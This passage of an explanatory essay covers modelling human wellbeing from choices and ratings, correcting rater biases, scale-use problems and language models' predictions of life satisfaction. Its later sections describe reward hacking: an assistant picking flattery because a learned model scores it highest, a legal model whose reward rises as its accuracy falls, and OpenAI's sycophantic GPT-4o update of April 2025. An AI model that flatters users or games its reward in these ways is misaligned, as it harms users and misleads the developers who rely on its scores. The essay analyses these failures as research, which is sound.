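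They tested this with simulated raters and a simulated agent that sometimes moved at random near dangerous squares. Accurate beliefs gave the best results at three of the four levels of randomness. At the remaining level, where the agent moved at random 10 percent of the time, raters who wrongly assumed it never did produced a better agent.

Some participants then watched a video of a car driving well, and others watched one of a car drifting across lanes and crashing, before comparing 15 pairs of clips. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers in which they were extremely confident. Still, the experiment suggests that a single video can change people's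 stated preferences.

That is useful if the video is typical of how the car drives and manipulative if it isn't. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the system's current behaviour, including its failures. The same standard would help in surveys of wellbeing. When Adler and colleagues told people that many patients adapt to chronic illness, more of them chose a happy life in poor health. An equally true statement about the patients who never adapt might have had the opposite effect.

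A developer can instead leave raters' beliefs alone and account for them in the model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a rater who wrongly thinks a robot has grasped a ball. If the developer knows the rater believes this, he can count her praise in favour of grasping the ball rather than whatever the robot did. This avoids influencing the rater, but the developer has to work out what she believes.

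### Teaching people how to answer

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) goes further and changes how people answer so that their answers fit the statistical model. Suppose raters compare two clips of delivery vans. One van delivers three parcels and then turns into a dead end, while the other delivers one and is on its way to ten more addresses. A rater who counts results so far prefers the first van, and one who judges the driver's decisions prefers the second. If the statistical model assumes that raters judge one way and they judge the other way, it will learn the wrong preferences.

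The researchers tried three ways of getting raters to follow a chosen model: showing them the quantities it uses, training them to apply it, and rewording the question. The first works only as a demonstration, because it requires knowing the true utilities in advance. Rewording helped less reliably than they had hoped, with significant effects only for some models in some settings.

This seems harmless for the vans, because everyone wants the parcels delivered and the training only settles what the question means. But training people to compare the two jobs by adding up the pleasure in each day would teach them Bentham's theory of wellbeing, and would have the same drawback as telling them to judge the jobs by their effect on health.

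One way to tell the difference is to check whether people with different values still give different answers after the training. A rater who cares about speed and one who cares about safety can both learn to judge the quality of a van driver's decisions and still disagree about which driver is better. If training makes the disagreement disappear, the modeller needs to know whether people had misunderstood the question or have just learned which answer the researchers want.

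### Who decides which answers count

All these methods let someone set aside what people first said. *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2007), an earlier paper by Bernheim and Rangel, starts from the principle that it is better to give people what they would choose for themselves than what someone else would choose for them. Discarding suspect choices is in tension with this principle. Suppose a woman wants the demanding job whenever she has just talked to an ambitious friend, and the job with more sleep whenever she is tired. An economist who values achievement might discard the answers she gave when tired, while one who values rest might discard the others, and both could say they were respecting her choices.

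A defender of correction can reply that using every answer is also a decision. If a company's app records what people choose to watch at two in the morning, a modeller who counts those choices equally with others has decided how much they matter. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks raw data are neutral, but it doesn't show that the modeller's judgement is better than the user's. A company that profits from late-night viewing also has a reason to treat those choices as sound.

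One safeguard is to limit what counts as a mistake. Bernheim's rule about misunderstood information would allow a modeller to correct for the sign about stale cake but not for the ambitious friend. Another is to favour corrections that help people who are making a mistake and do little harm to those who aren't, which Colin Camerer and colleagues (2003) call asymmetric paternalism. Automatic enrolment in a pension is a standard example because anyone who doesn't want the pension can opt out, whereas a user can't opt out of a change to her recommendations if the model makes it without telling her.

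Thaler and Sunstein propose a publicity test, under which a government should not use a method it would be unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. A modeller could meet this standard by publishing, before she sees the answers, the conditions she will treat as suspect, and by reporting results with and without the correction. Readers could then see whether the conclusion came from the data or the exclusions.

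People can also judge the correction themselves. Hausman describes a purified preference as an account of what matters to a person, which she can affirm or dispute. The philosopher and economist João Ferreira defends measuring welfare by choices that people have confirmed. A modeller could tell the woman that, without the answers she gave when tired, the model recommends the demanding job, and ask whether she accepts that. Her reply would be better evidence than the modeller's guess about which mood to trust. But her mood may affect that reply too, so it would be wise to ask her more than once.

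## Testing a learned model of wellbeing

A modeller who reports results with and without a correction still has to decide which to believe. The usual test of a learned model is to fit it to some of the answers and measure how well it predicts the rest, but this test can favour the wrong model of wellbeing.

In the earlier example, the two jobs are equally good for people, but a focus on salary leads 73 percent to choose the one that pays $140,000. A model that has learned this bias gives the better-paid job a utility 1 higher than the other. It predicts that 73 percent of new respondents will choose that job, and its average cross-entropy loss is 0.58. A perfectly corrected model gives the jobs equal utility, predicts an even split, and has a loss of 0.69. The corrected model is the better model of wellbeing, but it scores worse because the held-back answers contain the same bias as the training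 answers.

The modeller can add the bias back when she tests the corrected model. If the model predicts answers from a utility gap of 0 plus a bias of 1, its loss is also 0.58. If its loss were still higher than the uncorrected model's, she would know that she had misdescribed the bias. But equal losses don't show that she described it correctly, because a utility gap of 1 with no bias fits the answers equally well. The pairwise accuracies that researchers report for wellbeing models therefore show only that the models have learned to predict people's answers.

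### Tests that can expose a bias

The easiest further test is to describe the same situation in several ways and compare the model's scores. If a model scores surgery higher when the description gives 34 of 100 patients as alive after five years than when it gives 66 as dead, the model has learned the framing effect along with the preference. A model with stable scores has avoided that fault, but it may still overrate money in every wording.

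Some rewordings of a question ought to change the score. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (2021), Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues asked about 3,000 American adults what they had been thinking of when they rated their wellbeing. Replacing "personal" with "family" in a question made people put far more weight on their relatives. People thought almost entirely about the present when asked about their happiness yesterday, but they also considered the past when asked the usual questions about happiness and life satisfaction. Before running the test, a modeller has to decide which rewordings preserve the question's meaning.

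She can also fit one model to choices and another to prices or trade-offs, and check whether they agree. Psychologists call such agreement *convergent validity*. If the models disagree, at least one is wrong or they measure different things. Agreement is better evidence when the methods have different weaknesses, because people are then unlikely to make the same mistake in both.

Asking people later how things went is the test most likely to expose a mistake that everyone makes. A model that overrates salary will predict too much satisfaction for people who took well-paid jobs, and their reports can reveal the error. A model that passes this test has *predictive validity*. Failure is harder to interpret because people choose their own jobs, and those who take jobs that allow little sleep may be the ones who cope best without it.

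A modeller can also test a correction where she already knows the answer, either on simulated people with known utilities and a known bias or on questions about something measurable. Because these conditions are favourable, failure counts against the correction, but success doesn't guarantee that it will work on questions about careers.

Good average results can hide bad ones for particular people. If a model judges 90 percent of comparisons correctly for nine-tenths of the population and 40 percent for the remaining tenth, its overall accuracy is 85 percent, but reversing its recommendations would be more accurate for the smaller group. If a job benefits half of people as much as it harms the other half, a model that predicts no effect would get the average right but be wrong about every person.

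### Whether ratings are a good yardstick

Asking people how things went usually means asking for a rating out of 10. Economists have long distrusted these ratings because nobody has defined a unit of satisfaction. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) tested them against what people did next, using about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. People in these surveys rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the researchers checked whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital in the following year.

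In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a set of facts that included income, education and marital status, though often by a small margin. For house moves in Germany, the rating accounted for 9.1 percent of the variation and the facts for 8.9 percent. Each extra point of satisfaction went with a roughly similar fall in the chance of leaving, which suggests that people treat the steps on the scale as similar in size.

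This is good evidence that ratings carry information about people's feelings. It is weaker evidence that ratings can reveal mistakes, because moving house is also a choice. Someone who wrongly blames her flat for her unhappiness will rate it badly and then move out. Kaiser and Oswald rely on comparing each person's ratings from different years, so their results don't show that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

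### How a scale can reverse a comparison

Suppose everyone in one town answers 6 out of 10, while in a second town half the people answer 4 and half answer 9. The averages are 6 and 6.5, so the second town seems better off. Now suppose everyone in both towns uses the scale in the same way, but a step near the middle stands for a bigger difference in wellbeing than a step near the top. If each step between 4 and 6 is worth 2 units of wellbeing and each step between 6 and 9 is worth 1, half the people in the second town are 4 units below everyone in the first and half are 3 units above, so the first town is better off on average. The order reverses whenever a lower step is worth more than one and a half times a higher one, and we can't determine from the ratings whether it is.

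Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show how general the problem is. Even if wellbeing follows a bell curve in both groups, the ranking of their averages is safe only if the two curves have exactly the same spread. Take one group with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and another with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Replacing every value x with e^x leaves each person in the same order, but the average of e^x is

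e^(mean + variance/2),

which is 2.7 for the first group and 3.1 for the second. The group that was behind is now ahead. Bond and Lang checked nine well-known areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions for ranking groups without extra assumptions in each.

The usual reply is that few people use a scale so unevenly. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that the useful question is how close ratings come to equal steps, since a small departure may make no practical difference. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured the departure by having people in the US and the UK drag the numbers 0 to 10 along a line until the gaps matched what they had meant. Their index is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value, so 0 means equal steps and 1 means a single step covers the whole range. The average was 0.17, and about 36 percent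 said they had intended equal steps.

The two towns are a fragile case by that standard, because an index of only 0.05 is enough to reverse their order if the larger gaps fall in the right place. Most published results are harder to reverse. Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some stretching of the scale could reverse the sign of about 60 percent of them, but stretching of the average size could reverse only about 25 percent. Stretching of that size reversed almost none of the results that were statistically significant at the 5 percent level and that the papers based their conclusions on.

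The amount of income that would make up for unemployment varied a great deal even when the rating scale was stretched only modestly. Ratings are therefore more reliable for confirming that sleep matters than for confirming how much pay an hour of it is worth, yet a model of wellbeing consists largely of such trade-offs.

Researchers have proposed ways to rely less on the assumption that the steps on a wellbeing scale are equal. One is to compare medians. Stretching the scale doesn't change which person is in the middle, so it doesn't change which group has the higher median. But the median also stays the same when people already in the bottom half become worse off. Response times can also help, because people tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two numbers.

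### When people use the scale differently

So far we have assumed that everyone uses the scale in the same way, but some people give high numbers to everything and some avoid the ends. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) measures these habits with *calibration questions*, which should have the same answer for everyone. One asks how dark a circle on the screen is, from 0 to 100. If two people see the same circle and give different numbers, they are probably using the scale differently.

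The researchers describe each person by a *shifter*, which moves all their answers up or down, and a *stretcher*, which spreads their answers out or squeezes them together. Suppose the average person rates three circles at 20, 50 and 80, and Ben rates them at 40, 60 and 80. Ben squeezes the average person's 60-point range into 40 points. If he rates his life satisfaction at 50, a quarter of the way from 40 to 80, that corresponds to 35 on the average person's scale, a quarter of the way from 20 to 80.

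In practice, a few circles give too noisy an estimate to correct Ben's own score, so Benjamin and colleagues correct the statistics for whole groups. Among about 3,350 online workers, removing random error and differences in scale use cut the variance of reported wellbeing by more than half. The correction barely changed how life satisfaction related to people's characteristics, but it changed several results for anxiety. To check the method against known answers, the researchers asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and also give it in ordinary units. The two matched more closely after the correction.

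Rating circles captures only the habits that people carry from one question to another, which accounted for about three-fifths of the differences in scale use. Rating a short description of an imaginary person's life would better capture the habits people have when rating life satisfaction, but readers fill in missing details from their own lives. Some people also answer only with round numbers such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that education predicts who does this, and that the habit has led researchers to underestimate how much income adds to life satisfaction.

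Testing a wellbeing model against people's ratings can be misleading. Benjamin and colleagues found that demographic groups use rating scales differently, so a model that knows people's age and education can predict their ratings better by learning who tends to give high numbers, without learning anything more about who has higher wellbeing.

### Language models as predictors of life satisfaction

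A language model can predict a person's wellbeing rating from a description of their circumstances at far less cost than a survey. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions for 64,000 people in 64 countries. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points on a 10-point scale. An ordinary regression was off by 1.37, though it had the advantage of learning from other answers in the same survey.

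The errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. The models also missed most of the differences between countries. After adjusting for people's circumstances, actual satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, while the predictions mostly stayed within half a point of it. Predictions were worse in poorer countries with less internet access, which supply less of the text that language models learn from.

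In one experiment, the researchers gave four language models invented research findings about how unicorn voices and dinosaur companions affect life satisfaction. Three of the four then predicted intermediate effects for phrases whose wording fell between the two, as if similar words implied similar effects. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), the published version, concludes that such models are not a valid substitute for asking people.

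Newer models do better on some of this. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (September 2026), Powdthavee gave six current models profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The profiles covered income, work, family, hardship, trust and religion, but not happiness or life satisfaction. Each model returned one number from 1 to 10 per person. People's actual satisfaction rose by 0.22 points with each of ten steps up the income ladder. In the models' answers it rose by 0.24 to 0.28 points, which is slightly too much.

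The models did much worse at predicting how much satisfaction varies among people with similar incomes. Within income groups, the standard deviation of actual satisfaction averaged 2.17. For the predictions, it ranged from 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna (60 percent too small) to 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash (24 percent too small). The pattern across groups was broadly right, with both predicted and actual satisfaction varying more among poorer people than among most richer people.

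When a model gives its best guess for each person, its predictions unavoidably vary less than people's real satisfaction. If a profile accounts for 30 percent of the variance in satisfaction, the best possible guesses have a standard deviation √0.3, or about 55 percent, of the real one. Powdthavee found that regressions fitted to the survey's own answers also compress the spread. A wider spread isn't necessarily better, because part of it may be randomness in the model's output.

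The compression matters most for finding people who are badly off. Suppose that satisfaction follows a bell curve with a mean of 7. With a standard deviation of 2.17, about 1 person in 19 has a score that rounds to 3 or below. With a standard deviation of 0.86, about 1 in 40,000 does. A government that counted miserable people from such predictions would conclude that it had almost none. (Real answers don't follow a bell curve exactly, but Powdthavee confirms that the models often got the number of very low scores wrong.)

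Stretching the predictions until their spread matched the survey's would improve the estimated number of people with low scores, but it wouldn't identify the right people. A healthy, married man with a good salary may be miserable for reasons that aren't in his profile, and he gets the same high prediction as a contented man with the same profile. The models did broadly identify the income groups in which low scores are concentrated. That could help a government decide where to send interviewers, but the government would still need the interviews to find out who needs help.

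### What happens when a system searches for high scores

A model that only describes people can be wrong about rare cases without doing much harm. But a system that searches for whatever the model scores highest may find those rare cases. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible outputs, two of them common and one rare. In a version with invented values, 49 percent of an assistant's replies are good advice, 49 percent are mediocre advice and 2 percent are flattery. Their true values to the user are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and their ratings for how pleasing they are are 0.2, 0.1 and 1. A learned model of the user's wellbeing that gives 60 percent of its weight to true value and 40 percent to pleasingness scores good advice at 0.56, mediocre advice at 0.34 and flattery at 0.58.

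This model looks excellent on ordinary replies, where the correlation between score and true value is 0.88. The assistant can then write several replies and send the one with the highest score.

| Replies to choose from | Average score | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

Suppose an assistant drafts several replies and sends the one that the learned model of wellbeing scores highest. Choosing among a few replies helps, because good advice replaces mediocre advice. With 100 replies, at least one is usually flattery, and the assistant sends it because it gets the highest score. The score never falls as the number of replies grows, so a developer who watched only the score would think the system was still improving.

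Leo Gao and colleagues found this pattern in 2023 when they trained language models to score highly on learned reward models, using a separate, larger reward model in place of human judgement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recounts that the gap between the two reward models' scores grew predictably as training continued. It also describes recent reward models that reason before they score. These consistently beat simpler ones on validation questions, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used them to train a system. Accuracy on held-back comparisons is therefore a poor guide to which reward model is safer to use as a goal.

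Not every error does this kind of damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that adds the same amount to every score. Its scores are all wrong, but the options are still in the right order, so choosing the highest-scoring option does no harm. Errors become dangerous when they are largest for the options that a search favours, as with flattery.

A model's accuracy can start to fall early in training, even as its reward rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer legal questions and tested it along the way. Between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, its average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end, it gave wrong answers to 141 of 320 questions that it had answered correctly before training, and correct answers to only 4 that it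 had previously gotten wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

To run this test on a model of wellbeing, a developer lets a system search harder and harder for high scores and, at each stage, asks people who live with the results how things are going. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests also checking whether the correlation between score and independent judgement weakens as the average score rises. Using a language model as the independent judge is risky. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) fitted a predictor to answers that language models had written to attract different levels of engagement online. Its predictions correlated slightly negatively with the votes real users gave to real answers.

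### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made the underlying model, GPT-4o, markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

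OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. The new version generally did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users.

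Like the thumbs-up signal used in training, the users' trial measured whether people liked the replies, through ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it could easily share that signal's fault. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Asking the trial users a month later whether the advice had done them good would have been a more independent test, though much slower. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the figures look good.

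### A protocol for judging a correction

Suppose a hospital wants to know how much extra it must pay nurses on permanent night shifts to leave them as well off as nurses on days. (All the figures here are invented.) A model fitted to nurses' stated choices gives $4,000 a year. A modeller thinks nurses focus too much on the money when they answer, and her corrected model gives $9,000.

Before collecting more data, she writes down what she counts as wellbeing, which answers she thinks are biased, and what result would make her abandon the correction. She chooses life satisfaction after a year as her measure, but also asks whether the nurses would make the same choice again, and decides in advance what to do if the two disagree. Many nurses on nights might be less satisfied but willing to choose nights again for their children's sake. Which measure to follow in that case depends on what wellbeing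 is.

Next, she runs three tests that take little effort. She adds a bias of known size to simulated answers and checks that the correction removes it. She rewords the questions and checks that the $9,000 estimate barely changes. Finally, she puts the bias back into the corrected model and checks that it predicts the nurses' original answers about as well as the uncorrected model does. Failing any of these tests counts against the correction, but passing them all doesn't show that $9,000 is closer to the truth than $4,000.

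For that she needs outcomes. The hospital assigns volunteers to days or nights by lottery and varies the extra pay at random, so that the nurses on nights are not just the ones who like them. A year later, an interviewer who doesn't mention pay asks everyone about their life satisfaction, along with some calibration questions. Suppose that night work lowers satisfaction by 0.4 points and each extra $1,000 raises it by 0.05. The pay that makes up for nights is then

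0.4 / 0.05 = 8, or $8,000.

The corrected model is wrong by $1,000 and the uncorrected one by $4,000. Ratios like this are sensitive to how people use the scale, so she recalculates the figure assuming moderately uneven steps between scale points. If it stays between $7,000 and $10,000, the correction has improved the average estimate. If it ranges from $3,000 to $12,000, she can't tell from the ratings whether it has.

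A result of $5,000 would have counted against her correction. Even if the nurses had focused too much on money, a correction that moved the estimate from $1,000 too low to $4,000 too high would have made the model worse. She should also compare her correction with a crude one that adds $5,000 to every nurse's figure. If hers is no better at predicting which nurses will mind working nights, she has estimated the average bias but not which nurses have it. If the average improves while the model gets worse for nurses in debt, the hospital shouldn't use it to decide their shifts.

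If the hospital plans to let software design its rotas, it can also have the software find the rotas that each model scores highest, then try them on randomly chosen wards. The corrected model might give its highest score to a rota with plenty of sleep but no two shifts with the same colleagues, because nobody had thought to ask about colleagues. If nurses on that rota end up less satisfied than those on the uncorrected model's choice, the correction has failed to give the software a better goal, even if it improved the estimate of the pay for night work.
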